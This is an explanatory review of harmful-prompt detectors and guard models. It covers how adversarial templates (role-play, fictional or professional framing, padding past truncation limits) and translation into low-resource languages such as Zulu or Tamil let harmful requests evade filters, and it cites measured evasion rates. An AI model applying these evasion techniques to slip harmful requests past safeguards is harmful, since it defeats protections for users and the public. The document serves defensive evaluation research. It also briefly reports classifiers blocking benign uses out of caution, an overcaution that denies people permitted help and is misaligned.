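# Detecting harmful prompts before the model answers: adversarial templates and low-resource languages

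## What is an input-side detector, and how is it scored?

An input-side detector is any filter that labels a user's prompt harmful or harmless before the main language model starts to answer. Chatbot companies usually train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with breaking into a computer network. That training is not reliable enough on its own, so companies such as Google and Anthropic add filters around the model.

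Two well-known ways to get past these detectors are to wrap the request in text that disguises it and to write it in a language for which the detector had little training data. A person can also do both at once.

### The path of one prompt

An input-side detector reads a user's prompt before the main model does and gives it a score that rises with the estimated chance that the prompt is harmful. If the score exceeds a threshold that the developers set beforehand, the chat service blocks the prompt or sends it on for a closer check. Otherwise the prompt reaches the main model, which may still refuse it. If the main model answers, an output classifier can read the answer as it appears and cut it off.

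Real systems don't always keep these stages separate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced separate input and output checks with an "exchange classifier", which first judges the prompt alone and then keeps judging the growing answer together with the prompt. A detector that reads only the input can miss attacks that scatter a request across a long text, because nothing looks harmful until the model starts putting the pieces together. Paid testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair of checks and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. That is about half the rate, although an estimate based on only 2 cases is uncertain.

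A detector can be a guard model, which is a separate language model trained to label prompts (and often answers) as safe or unsafe. Running a second large model on every prompt takes a lot of compute. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used less compute by training a small classifier to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from numbers that Gemini already computes while reading the prompt. They set two thresholds on the classifier's score. Prompts below the lower one pass, prompts above the upper one are flagged, and a full language model judges the uncertain ones in between. The language model handled about 8% of prompts, and the combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

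### Payload and template

A user who wants to know how to make lentil soup could ask directly, or could ask for a scene from a school play in which a grandmother teaches her grandson to make it. The request for soup instructions is the payload. The text that sets up the play is a template, which anyone can reuse around a different payload. An adversarial template is one that people reuse because it gets harmful payloads past a filter or gets the main model to answer them. A templated prompt is a payload inside an adversarial template.

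*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), from a team centred on the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, used GPT-4 to extract the plain request from each of about 16,850 harmful user prompts in real chat logs, then list the tricks around it. The researchers found some 105,000 tricks, an average of about six per prompt, and merging near-duplicates left about 5,700. The templates people use in practice therefore usually combine several tricks, such as a genre, a format and a made-up context.

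Harmless prompts can use the same templates as harmful ones, since people do write plays. A detector that had learned only to flag the play template would catch every harmful request inside it and score perfectly on a test made up of such prompts, but it would also block harmless requests in the same template. For this reason, the training set in *WildTeaming at Scale*, 262,000 prompts with answers, contains four kinds of prompt: plain harmful, plain harmless, templated harmful and templated harmless. A test also needs harmless templated prompts, because only they can reveal a detector that reacts to the template.

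### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little text or labelled data for training, however many people speak it. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sorted languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages on which most language models train. They counted a language as high-resource above 1%, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Bengali, with 285 million native speakers, is low-resource by this rule.

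Other researchers group languages differently. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, also went by available data, but put Bengali in the middle group and Hindi in the top one. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 papers that use the term and found no agreed definition. Lack of data was the most common criterion, but some papers went by the number of speakers or the lack of software tools. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) lists work that applied the label even to Chinese. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) treats being low-resource as a state that a language can leave, as Arabic has. So when two tests report different results for "low-resource languages", the first thing to check is whether they mean the same languages.

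The kind of data available in a language also matters for a detector. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) counts labelled datasets and unlabelled text (Wikipedia pages) separately, and sorts the world's languages into six classes. The top class has seven languages, while the bottom class has 2,191, with about a billion speakers and almost no data of either kind. Bengali is in the third class from the top, among languages with plenty of text on the web but too few labelled datasets. A language model may understand such a language quite well while nobody has collected the harmful and harmless example prompts that a detector would need to learn from.

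### What a detector can read inside a model

A guard model takes the text of the prompt as input, while other detectors use the main model's internal numbers.

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state.

Attention heads carry information from one token to another. Each layer has many of them. When a head processes token $i$, it computes an attention weight $a_{ij}$ for that token and every earlier token $j$. The weights are positive and add up to 1. From each token's hidden state the head also makes a second vector, the value $v_j$. The head output is the weighted sum

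$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

which the model, after one more multiplication, adds to the hidden state of token $i$. An attention weight thus records where a head draws from, and the head output also depends on what was there to draw. A head can put nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, in which case it passes on almost nothing.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the main model's hidden-state vectors. For a vector $x$, it computes the score $s = w \cdot x + b$. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that harmful prompts tend to score high and harmless ones low. The probe adds very little computation because the main model has to compute the hidden states anyway. It counts as an input-side detector if it classifies the prompt before the model produces the first word of its answer.

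A probe scores each token in a prompt, and the way those scores are combined can determine whether the detector catches a harmful payload inside a template. Suppose the payload has 10 tokens that score +5 each, and the template around it has 490 tokens that score −1 each. With a threshold of zero, a detector that averages the scores gets −0.88 and passes the prompt, while one that takes the maximum gets +5 and flags it. Kramár and colleagues built probes that rely on the highest-scoring token for this reason, so that they don't miss a short harmful passage in a long text. But a single outlying token could then get a harmless conversation flagged, so Cunningham and colleagues average over neighbouring tokens when training their probes.

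### Counting hits and false alarms

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that a detector flags, and the miss rate is the share that it passes as safe. A recall of 90% means a miss rate of 10%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

Precision depends heavily on how rare harmful prompts are. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 prompts are harmful, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 900 of the harmful prompts and 990 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 900 out of 1,890, or about 48%. If only 100 of the 100,000 prompts were harmful, precision would be about 8%. Lower recall also reduces precision. If there were 1,000 harmful prompts but recall fell to 50% in another language, the detector would flag 500 of them and still flag 990 harmless prompts,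 so precision would be about 34%.

F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

It is high only when both are high. It also inherits precision's dependence on the mix of prompts, as the same detector shows on a test set that is half harmful:

| Prompts | Recall | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, of which 1,000 harmful | 90% | 900 | 990 | 48% | 0.62 |
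| 100,000, of which 1,000 harmful | 50% | 500 | 990 | 34% | 0.40 |
| 2,000, of which 1,000 harmful | 90% | 900 | 10 | 99% | 0.94 |
| 2,000, of which 1,000 harmful | 50% | 500 | 10 | 98% | 0.66 |

A detector can therefore score an F1 of 0.94 on a balanced test even if most of its alarms in live use are false. Macro-F1 can overstate performance even more. It is the average of two F1 scores, one with "harmful" as the class to find and one with "harmless". In the table's first row, the harmless class scores 0.99, which raises the average to 0.81.

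Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate. Many tests cannot measure both. *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models* (Vajjala, 2025) uses four multilingual test sets, but three contain only harmful prompts, so a program that flagged everything would score 100% on those three.

Figures from live services don't measure recall. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system, run silently on Anthropic's real traffic, flagged 0.05% of it, compared with 0.38% for the earlier version. These are shares of all traffic, because nobody has labelled every live conversation. If harmful traffic is rare, the final system's false positive rate is at most roughly 0.05%. Setting the threshold means choosing which errors to accept. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5.1's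 classifiers would continue to block some benign or borderline uses "out of an abundance of caution", because the model had become more capable at cyberattacks.

### Where guard models came from

Before guard models, a developer who wanted a filter could use one built for online comments, but such tools had fixed policies and did not distinguish a user's request from an assistant's reply. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta took Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it further on part of a set of about 14,000 labelled prompts and answers. Their model reads a list of forbidden categories along with the conversation, then generates "safe" or "unsafe" as its first word. The probability of that word is the score.

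Inan and colleagues measured Llama Guard's performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on prompts from its own dataset and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations, where it still beat the older tools they tried. All the fine-tuning data was in English, and Inan and colleagues did not guarantee adequate performance in other languages.

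The first guard models also did badly on templated prompts, so Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, trained one on 87,000 examples that included many of them, both harmful and harmless. Without a filter, the chat model they tested complied with 79.8% of harmful templated prompts and refused none of the harmless ones. With WildGuard, it complied with 2.4% of the harmful prompts and refused 0.4% of the harmless ones. With another guard model, Aegis-Guard, those figures were 12.4% and 16%. WildGuard's result deserves some caution because the filter checked answers as well as prompts, and the test prompts came from the same template-mixing method that had produced much of its training data. People also find it hard to judge prompts. The three annotators who labelled each item in WildGuard's test set agreed only moderately on which prompts were harmful.

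The concern about languages dates from October 2023, two months before Llama Guard. Yong and colleagues translated 520 harmful English requests into twelve languages with Google Translate and sent them to GPT-4. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English but 53% in Zulu. It complied with only 16% in Guarani, largely because many replies were too garbled or off-topic to count. An attacker who tried all four low-resource languages would have succeeded with 79% of the requests, compared with 22% for the four medium-resource languages and 11% for the four high-resource ones.

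Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 prompts and found a smaller effect in the same direction. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 3.6% of prompts in high-resource languages and 10.2% in low-resource ones. For Bengali, one of several languages both teams tested, the rates were similar, at 12.7% with these prompts and 13.3% with the Google-translated ones. Deng's team then joined the translated prompts to a popular role-play template in English. GPT-4's rate of unsafe answers rose to 28% for English prompts and averaged 41% for the other languages, but how well-resourced the language was now made little difference. They guess that the template dominates the model's response.

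Both teams tested chat models and suspected the cause was that the models had learned many languages from the web but received safety training mostly in English. A guard model built on a multilingual language model and trained on English labels could have the same mismatch, and Vajjala found gaps between languages in all five safety classifiers she tested.

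## How well do guard models catch harmful requests inside adversarial templates?

Developers make a guard model by training an ordinary language model further on labelled prompts. For a prompt $x$ whose correct label consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training reduces the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

The loss is close to zero when the model gives the correct label a probability close to 1. If the label is the single token "unsafe", the loss is minus the logarithm of that token's probability.

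Guard models differ in the labels they use. Llama Guard labels a prompt "safe" or "unsafe", and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial". *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the American company Astroware AI, describes a guard that chooses among 75 labels, each combining a verdict with a category of harm. A chat service needs only the verdict to block a prompt, but the category can help it decide which prompts to send to a person rather than block. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads a policy that the developer has written and applies it to the prompt.

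### How a template misleads a guard

Some templates give the model a character to play, or present the request as fiction, research or an emergency. Others change the request's form, for instance by asking for a table or putting the request inside computer code, or replace words that reveal the harm with code words. Many add unrelated instructions about style or length. A guard can fail on such prompts because the surrounding text obscures the harmful request, or because the guard has learned to recognise templates rather than harm.

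In the simplest case, the harmful request never reaches the guard. Guards process a limited amount of text at a time (Astroware trained HaloGuard on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens), so a developer who truncates longer texts may cut off the harmful part. An attacker can exploit this by putting a long harmless passage before the request. *HaloGuard 1.0* proposes splitting long texts into overlapping windows, classifying each one, and flagging the whole text if any window looks unsafe. But each extra window adds a chance of a false alarm. If a guard wrongly flagged 4% of harmless windows and its errors were independent, it would flag about 15% of harmless texts that are four windows long. The real figure would probably be lower because overlapping windows share text.

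Guards learn to recognise templates rather than harm because using any feature that predicts the label lowers the training loss, even if the feature has nothing to do with harm. Suppose 95 of every 100 training prompts that begin with "Imagine you are" are harmful. A guard that relies only on those words and gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of about 0.20 on these prompts, compared with 0.69 if it gave a probability of 0.5. That guard would block harmless prompts with the same opening and could miss harmful ones that open differently.

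An experiment in *WildTeaming at Scale* shows how strong this effect can be, although it tested chat models that refuse prompts rather than guards that flag them. The researchers added different parts of their dataset to the training of Llama 2. With all four kinds of prompt, the model complied with 1.7% of harmful templated prompts and refused 1.6% of harmless ones. With only the harmful kinds, it complied with 0.2% of the harmful templated prompts but refused 54.4% of the harmless ones. Plain examples of harm did little to help the model resist harmful requests inside templates, since it complied with 57.5% of them when only the plain kinds were added.

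A small detector from Protect AI may have learned only the wording of attacks. In *GuardNet* (2026), it got a perfect F1 on a test set that overlaps with public data, but an F1 of zero on 200 requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. *GuardNet* attributes the drop to memorised data. But the JailbreakBench requests are plain, and Protect AI trained its detector to find prompt injections, which are instructions meant to override a developer's. Plain harmful requests contain no such instructions, so the detector may have scored zero only because it wasn't trained to detect harm.

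### What WildTeaming's accuracy figures measure

WildTeaming built training data meant to make such shortcuts less useful. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plain harmful requests in 13 risk categories and as many plain harmless ones. Many of the harmless requests only sound dangerous, such as a question about hacking a path through a jungle. GPT-4 and another language model, Mixtral, then rewrote the requests with several tricks each (two to seven for the harmful ones), drawn from the 500 most common groups of tricks in real chat logs. Filtering left 82,728 harmful templated prompts and 78,706 harmless ones.

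The harmful and harmless templated prompts went through nearly the same process, so much of their wording matches. "You are a" occurs 15,371 times in the harmful prompts and 17,159 times in the harmless ones. But "I want you" occurs 9,141 times in the harmful prompts and only 3,424 times in the harmless ones, so a guard trained on this data could still learn to treat the phrase as a sign of harm.

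When a language model rewrites a request, it can accidentally make a harmful one harmless or a harmless one harmful. The researchers therefore trained a classifier, based on Llama 2, to filter the rewritten prompts. It removed low-risk prompts from the harmful set and selected low-risk prompts for the harmless set. GPT-4 labelled most of the classifier's training data in four passes with different instructions, and the researchers kept a label only if all four passes agreed. In a test on 3,091 prompts, the classifier matched human labels on 90% of the plain prompts and 81% of the templated ones.

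Those two percentages measure how often an internal data filter agreed with people, not how well a guard model performs. They are accuracies, so they don't separate missed harm from false alarms. The researchers also left out prompts on which no two annotators agreed, and those were probably among the hardest.

If the filter got about one templated prompt in five wrong, some of the templated prompts in the training dataset probably have the wrong label. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) describes WildGuard's dataset as an offshoot of this one, so some of the errors may have carried over. HaloGuard's developers then used WildGuard's data.

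WildTeaming built the harmful part of its test set by wrapping requests from HarmBench, another public collection, in one to five tricks each. It kept 2,000 prompts that had got past at least one weak chat model. The harmless part has only 210 prompts, which at least three people had judged harmless. The tricks in the harmful part come from the same 500 groups as those in the training data, so a guard trained on WildTeaming's prompts is tested on new requests in familiar templates.

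### Templates outside the training data

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new prompts that Young wrote to see how guards handle unfamiliar ones. About half of the new prompts present a harmful request as part of someone's work, such as academic research or a company's business.

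Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate guard overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because more than a third of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. An accuracy of 33.8% means that Qwen3Guard labelled 49 of the new prompts correctly. It therefore caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones, a recall of 29% to 36%, depending on how many of the 49 were harmless. The same reasoning puts its recall on the public prompts above 80%, so the difference in the share of harmless prompts explains little of the drop in accuracy.

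Young suspects the guards had seen public prompts during training. But the new prompts may also be harder, since a harmful request in professional language resembles legitimate work far more than a famous role-play template does. The new prompts also include ten cases at the edge of policy and ten about mental-health crises, which guards with different policies may label differently. A better test of novelty would match old and new prompts by type of disguise and by how harmful the request is.

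Young's set-up may account for some of the low scores. Young gave each guard a system prompt and used a set of rules, some based on keywords, to interpret its reply, and either step could have lowered a guard's score. The three versions of Llama Guard in the test, one of them a community copy, flagged only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful prompts, even though most of those prompts came from public collections. A newer version, Llama Guard 4, scored an F1 of 97.2 on HarmBench's requests in tests by HaloGuard's developers, though the prompts were also different.

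IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2's accuracy fell the least on the new prompts, by 6.5 percentage points. But it and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard were the only two guards that sometimes responded to a harmful request by writing harmful content instead of giving a verdict. Templates can sometimes get a guard model to comply because it is still a language model that can follow instructions.

### HaloGuard 1.0 and its corrected labels

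HaloGuard's developers tried to build training data in which a template's wording wouldn't indicate whether a prompt was harmful. They began with a written policy divided into 2,940 narrow topics. For each harmful topic, language models generated harmful prompts and harmless ones with similar vocabulary but a different purpose. For example, prompts about committing arson have counterparts about how investigators examine a fire. The developers then applied the same disguises, including more than 60 types of template, to the harmful and harmless prompts. The full dataset, including evaluation and test portions, has 1.26 million prompts in 46 languages, and 35% of the prompts are harmful. The developers used the training portion to train two guards, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters.

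On seven English test sets, the smaller HaloGuard model averaged an F1 of 90.9 and the larger one 92.1. Among the other guards compared, PolyGuard-Qwen had the highest average at 87.0, while Qwen3Guard-8B averaged 86.2 and Llama Guard 4 averaged 75.9. On WildGuard's test set, which includes many templated prompts, the two HaloGuard models scored 95.9 and 96.2. The best score from any other guard was 88.9, and Llama Guard 4 scored 73.0.

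HaloGuard's training data included 49,550 prompts from WildGuard's dataset and the training portions of three of the other six test sets, but none of the test portions, so these tests don't measure how well it handles unseen kinds of template. This overlap may not explain its whole lead. On an OpenAI moderation test set that isn't among the listed training sources, the smaller HaloGuard model beat the best other guard by 2.7 points and the larger one by 6.4.

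The smaller model appeared to miss 9.5% of harmful prompts and flag 4.3% of harmless ones. The developers then reviewed 1,420 apparent errors from two rounds of testing and decided that in 731 cases, or 51%, the test set's label was wrong. They attributed 77% of the apparent misses to wrong labels, but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. After these corrections, the smaller model missed 3.1% of harmful prompts, flagged 3.2% of harmless ones, and had an F1 of 95.3.

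Some of the corrections are hard to dispute, since the test sets had labelled requests for a joke about men and a plan for world domination as harmful. The developers also accepted nearly all the false alarms as real errors, so they weren't excusing every error.

Even so, the method favours HaloGuard. The developers reviewed only prompts where the guard disagreed with the label, so a correction could turn a failure into a success but never the reverse. For example, if a test set wrongly labels a joke as harmful and the guard flags it, the false alarm goes unreviewed and counts as a success.

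For example, suppose a test set labels 1,000 prompts harmful and 1,000 harmless. A guard passes 95 of the prompts labeled harmful and flags 43 of those labeled harmless. Reviewers find that 73 of the 95 were actually harmless, which leaves only 22 misses. But if 5% of the other 905 prompts labeled harmful, which the guard flagged, were also harmless, it raised about 45 more false alarms. Its false positive rate would then be about 8%, but reviewing only its errors would give 4%. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls its corrected results conservative, but they could easily make the guard look better than it is.

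The developers also judged the labels by their own policy, which they had also used to generate the guard's training data. They didn't apply the corrections to the other guards, some of which may have allowed the same jokes. Only the original F1 of 90.9, not the corrected 95.3, can therefore be compared with PolyGuard-Qwen's 87.0. A fairer correction would have people who don't know any guard's verdict relabel a random sample of all the prompts, and then rescore every guard.

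Even the uncorrected error rates are somewhat unclear. One table gives the larger model a miss rate of 7.7%, and another 9.6%. A table of results by language shows the smaller model flagging 22.1% of harmless English prompts and missing 0.3% of harmful ones, but the accompanying text gives 4.3% and 9.5%. If the table is right, the balance between missed harm and false alarms depends heavily on the test set.

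### General models as judges

A general language model can also label prompts by following written instructions, without further training. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, tried this at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. They instructed the model to ignore any academic, fictional or technical framing and look for the core request. The model then drafts a verdict, critiques the draft, and gives a final verdict with a confidence level.

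Le and colleagues used a test set of 770 harmless prompts from users of public-service chatbots and 159 attacks that GPT-4o wrote and refined against such chatbots. They report precision and recall, from which the numbers of missed attacks and false alarms can be calculated. The small classifiers in the table are Protect AI's detector and Meta's Prompt Guard.

| Detector | Type | Attacks flagged (of 159) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 770) |
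|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | Small classifier | 25 (16%) | 37 (4.8%) |
| Protect AI | Small classifier | 63 (40%) | 133 (17.3%) |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Guard model | 86 (54%) | 74 (9.6%) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Guard model | 117 (74%) | 15 (1.9%) |
| GPT-5.1 | General model | 125 (79%) | 3 (0.4%) |
| GPT-5 mini | General model | 132 (83%) | 15 (1.9%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | General model | 138 (87%) | 30 (3.9%) |
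| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General model | 142 (89%) | 28 (3.6%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General model | 146 (92%) | 37 (4.8%) |

GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-safeguard are the easiest to compare because each flagged 15 harmless prompts. GPT-5 mini caught 15 more of the 159 attacks, a modest lead. Qwen3Guard did much worse, though Le and colleagues used its smallest version. They also tested a filter from Amazon. Judging by its precision and recall, it flagged 767 of the 770 harmless prompts but only 59 of the attacks, which looks more like a set-up mistake than a real result.

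The general models had an advantage because their instructions cover the same kinds of disguise that appear in the test, as well as the harmless commands that resemble attacks. The instructions also count a bare request to explain how phishing works as an attack, but not a request to explain how to identify phishing emails. Many guards would presumably allow both, so some of their apparent misses may be differences in policy. Every general model had a lower F1 when Le and colleagues replaced these instructions with OpenAI's published instructions for detecting jailbreaks.

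General models were also slower, taking 1.4 to 5.9 seconds per prompt, while the small classifiers took 0.04 seconds on an Apple M2 chip. Turning on the models' internal reasoning lowered F1 in every case, and combining several models brought small gains at best. GovTech uses Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which took about 1.5 seconds, as a filter for its live chatbots.

### Missed harm and false alarms

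On unfamiliar templates, guard models at their usual settings err mostly by letting harmful prompts through. Qwen3Guard-8B missed about two thirds of Young's new harmful prompts, and even gpt-oss-safeguard missed a quarter of the attacks in the Singapore test, while flagging few harmless prompts.

Lowering the threshold to catch more harmful prompts can also flag many more harmless ones. *CT0* (2026) tested a cybersecurity model of the same name on WildTeaming's test prompts without training it on that dataset. At one threshold, the model caught 88.9% of the harmful templated prompts and flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. At a lower threshold, it caught 95.5% and flagged 16.2%. These false positive rates are rough because they come from 14 and 34 flagged prompts out of 210. The true value of the 6.7% rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 11%.

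The developers also tried sending uncertain prompts, about a third of the total, to a slower second check. This caught 94.4% of the harmful prompts and flagged 14.8% of the harmless ones, which is hardly better than lowering the threshold. Precision was 98.4%, mostly because the test had almost ten harmful prompts for every harmless one.

A threshold that works for one kind of attack may also fail on another. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) compared detectors on a mixture of prompt injections and harmless texts. At their default thresholds, both versions of Prompt Guard missed more than 90% of the attacks. With thresholds set to flag at most 1% of harmless texts, no detector, including a general model used as a judge, caught more than 12.5% of the attacks. Prompt injections often contain no harmful request, so these rates don't carry over directly to guard models, but choosing a threshold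 for unfamiliar attacks is the same problem in both cases.

The gap therefore includes both missed harm and false alarms, but there is much less evidence on false alarms. WildTeaming's test set has 2,000 harmful templated prompts and 210 harmless ones, and Young's new set has 135 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones. The 770 harmless prompts from Singapore are ordinary questions and commands without adversarial templates, so they can't show whether a guard flags harmless requests because of the template.

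## How much worse do guard models perform in low-resource languages?

Most guard models perform worse outside English, but how much worse varies widely. Many lose only a few points in Indonesian or Vietnamese. Some catch almost no harmful prompts in Tamil or Burmese, while others catch nearly as many as in English but flag far more harmless ones.

### The same prompts in different languages

A fair comparison needs the same prompts in every language, since otherwise one language may have harder prompts. Three of the four test sets that Vajjala used meet this condition. Native speakers translated the first, 315 prompts from Deng and colleagues, into nine languages. People checked machine translations for the second, and translated or adapted the prompts by hand for the third. The exception, Aya Red-teaming, has about 900 prompts in each of eight languages, written separately for each one.

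Vajjala tested five guards on these sets, which together cover 18 languages: OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma, and two sizes of IBM's Granite Guardian. Their developers appear to have trained all five on English labels only. Granite Guardian was the most robust, perhaps because the general model it is built on handles more languages, but even its recall varied between languages.

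Vajjala charts the scores without exact figures but gives examples. The smaller Granite Guardian flagged a question about burning down an orphanage in English but passed it in Italian, Javanese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese. Italian has plenty of text on the web, so the problem isn't confined to low-resource languages. Some prompts labeled harmful in these sets are harmless, such as "Who are the people getting married?" They lower recall in every language, including English, so they probably explain little of the gap.

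In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) report how well guard models perform in English, Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. They translated 600 prompts from three English test sets with Google's translation system and had bilingual annotators correct the results. They also asked native speakers to write prompts about local topics, such as festivals and public figures, in both English and their own language. These local prompts include 210 to 240 harmful ones per language and as many harmless ones.

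The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Averaged over the models they tested, the other languages scored 5.7 points lower than English on the translated prompts and 6.1 points lower on the local ones. Tamil and Burmese had the lowest scores. The two drops are similar, which suggests that translation errors aren't the main cause.

Other prompts ask for content that breaks local taboos. Guards scored about 36 points lower on these than on the translated prompts, both in English and in the other languages. Not knowing local norms therefore seems to hurt guards much more than a change of language does. However, part of the gap arises because the area under the curve falls as harmful prompts become rarer, and the researchers counted the many merely "sensitive" prompts in this set as harmless.

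### A test built from guards' mistakes

RabakBench, a test from GovTech in Singapore, covers Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Singlish is an English-based creole with words from Malay, Tamil and Hokkien (a Chinese language). To build RabakBench, Chua, Tan and colleagues (*Lost in Localization*, 2025) collected comments from local web forums, rewrote some as requests to a chatbot, and used language models to find texts that guards mislabel. One model wrote a Singlish text, a guard labelled it, and another model suggested how to make the guard fail. The researchers kept harmful texts that the guard passed and harmless texts that it flagged, and a person removed those that made no sense.

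Three language models then labelled all 1,341 texts by majority vote, and GPT-4o mini translated them into the other three languages. Professional translators prepared the examples that guided GPT-4o mini, and language experts rated a sample of its translations.

Low scores on RabakBench therefore partly reflect how the test was built. The researchers aimed their search at OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon's and Microsoft's filters, Llama Guard 3, and a Singaporean guard called LionGuard. All but LionGuard are among the 13 systems they later scored. The texts from this search are only a minority of the test, but they make it harder than a random sample of Singlish would be. Because the search was in Singlish, it probably lowered the targeted guards' Singlish scores most, so the drop from Singlish to Tamil may understate how much worse these guards are in Tamil.

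Chua and colleagues contrast WildGuard's average F1 of 47.3 on RabakBench with the 86.1 its developers reported on English test sets. Most of this difference comes from the translations. WildGuard, which the search didn't target, still scored 78.9 in Singlish, but only 39.0 in Malay and 2.3 in Tamil.

F1 is also hard to interpret here because 76.6% of the texts are unsafe. A program that flagged every text would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 76.6%, and an F1 of about 87. Every guard's average F1 over the four languages was lower than that. A guard can therefore have a higher F1 in Tamil than in Singlish just because it flags more texts in Tamil, both safe and unsafe.

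### Rules supplied at run time

Most of these guards check for categories of harm that their developers fixed during training, but a health service in Nigeria, for example, might want to use its own rules instead. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well guards enforce such rules in ten African languages: Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. The work started with English questions from a collection by 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers and lawyers. One question is about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks.

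For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules about how a chatbot should respond. Two other language models then wrote conversations of three to five turns, some following the rules and some breaking them. The researchers used Google Translate to translate the rules and conversations into the African languages, and discarded translations that did badly in an automatic quality check. That left 2,307 translated conversations for the test.

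In this test a guard judges the chatbot's replies, so the scores don't directly measure how well it would detect harmful prompts. They are still useful for seeing how much a guard loses when the language changes. The researchers tested eight guards of three types, along with seven general models:

- Static guards (Llama Guard 3 and NVIDIA's NeMoGuard) use a fixed list of harms.
- Static multilingual guards (PolyGuard, CultureGuard and Qwen3Guard) also use a fixed list, but their developers trained them in several languages, though not specifically in African ones.
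- Dynamic guards (DynaGuard and two sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard) read the supplied rules along with the conversation.

Dynamic guards had a large advantage even in English. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 50.2, DynaGuard 82.1, and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard 97.3. This is unsurprising, because a chatbot can break a rule about health advice without saying anything on Llama Guard's list. When both the rules and the conversations were translated, the three guards scored 37.6, 75.4 and 78.3, so the dynamic guards still led by at least 37 points.

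The gain from multilingual training is less clear. PolyGuard was the only guard that did no worse in the African languages than in English, with F1 scores of 60.9 and 58.3 respectively. CultureGuard scored higher in the African languages, at 67.0, but that was down from 86.8 in English. Neither guard did meaningfully better than a program that flags every conversation, which would score 66.7 if half the conversations break the rules, as the dataset's construction suggests.

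The language of the rules also affects scores. On African-language conversations, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored 84.9 with English rules and 78.3 with translated ones, while the larger one scored 81.5 and 52.0. DynaGuard did better with translated rules, scoring 75.4 compared with 67.8 for English ones, so a developer would need to try both.

Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that safety training made the larger gpt-oss-safeguard too dependent on English patterns. But the general model OpenAI built it from also fell from 80.3 to 64.6 when the rules were translated, so safety training can explain only part of the drop. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard beat six of the seven general models on the African-language conversations, with either English or translated rules, so their scores don't support their conclusion that large general models consistently beat dynamic guards.

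### English against other languages

Scores in the table are comparable only within the same test, because the tests use different texts, measures and shares of harmful examples. The figures from Tasawong and colleagues are areas under the precision-recall curve, and the others are F1 scores.

| Test | Guard | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasawong and colleagues: translated prompts | Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 | 90.4 (average of seven) |
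| | Llama Guard 4 | 92.6 | 84.6 |
| | Qwen3Guard-8B | 94.1 | 90.6 |
| | OpenAI moderation | 88.0 | 78.3 |
| Abdullahi and colleagues: conversations, with translated rules | Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 37.6 (ten African languages) |
| | PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.9 |
| | CultureGuard | 86.8 | 67.0 |
| | Qwen3Guard-8B | 63.7 | 41.8 |
| | DynaGuard | 82.1 | 75.4 |
| | gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 97.3 | 78.3 |
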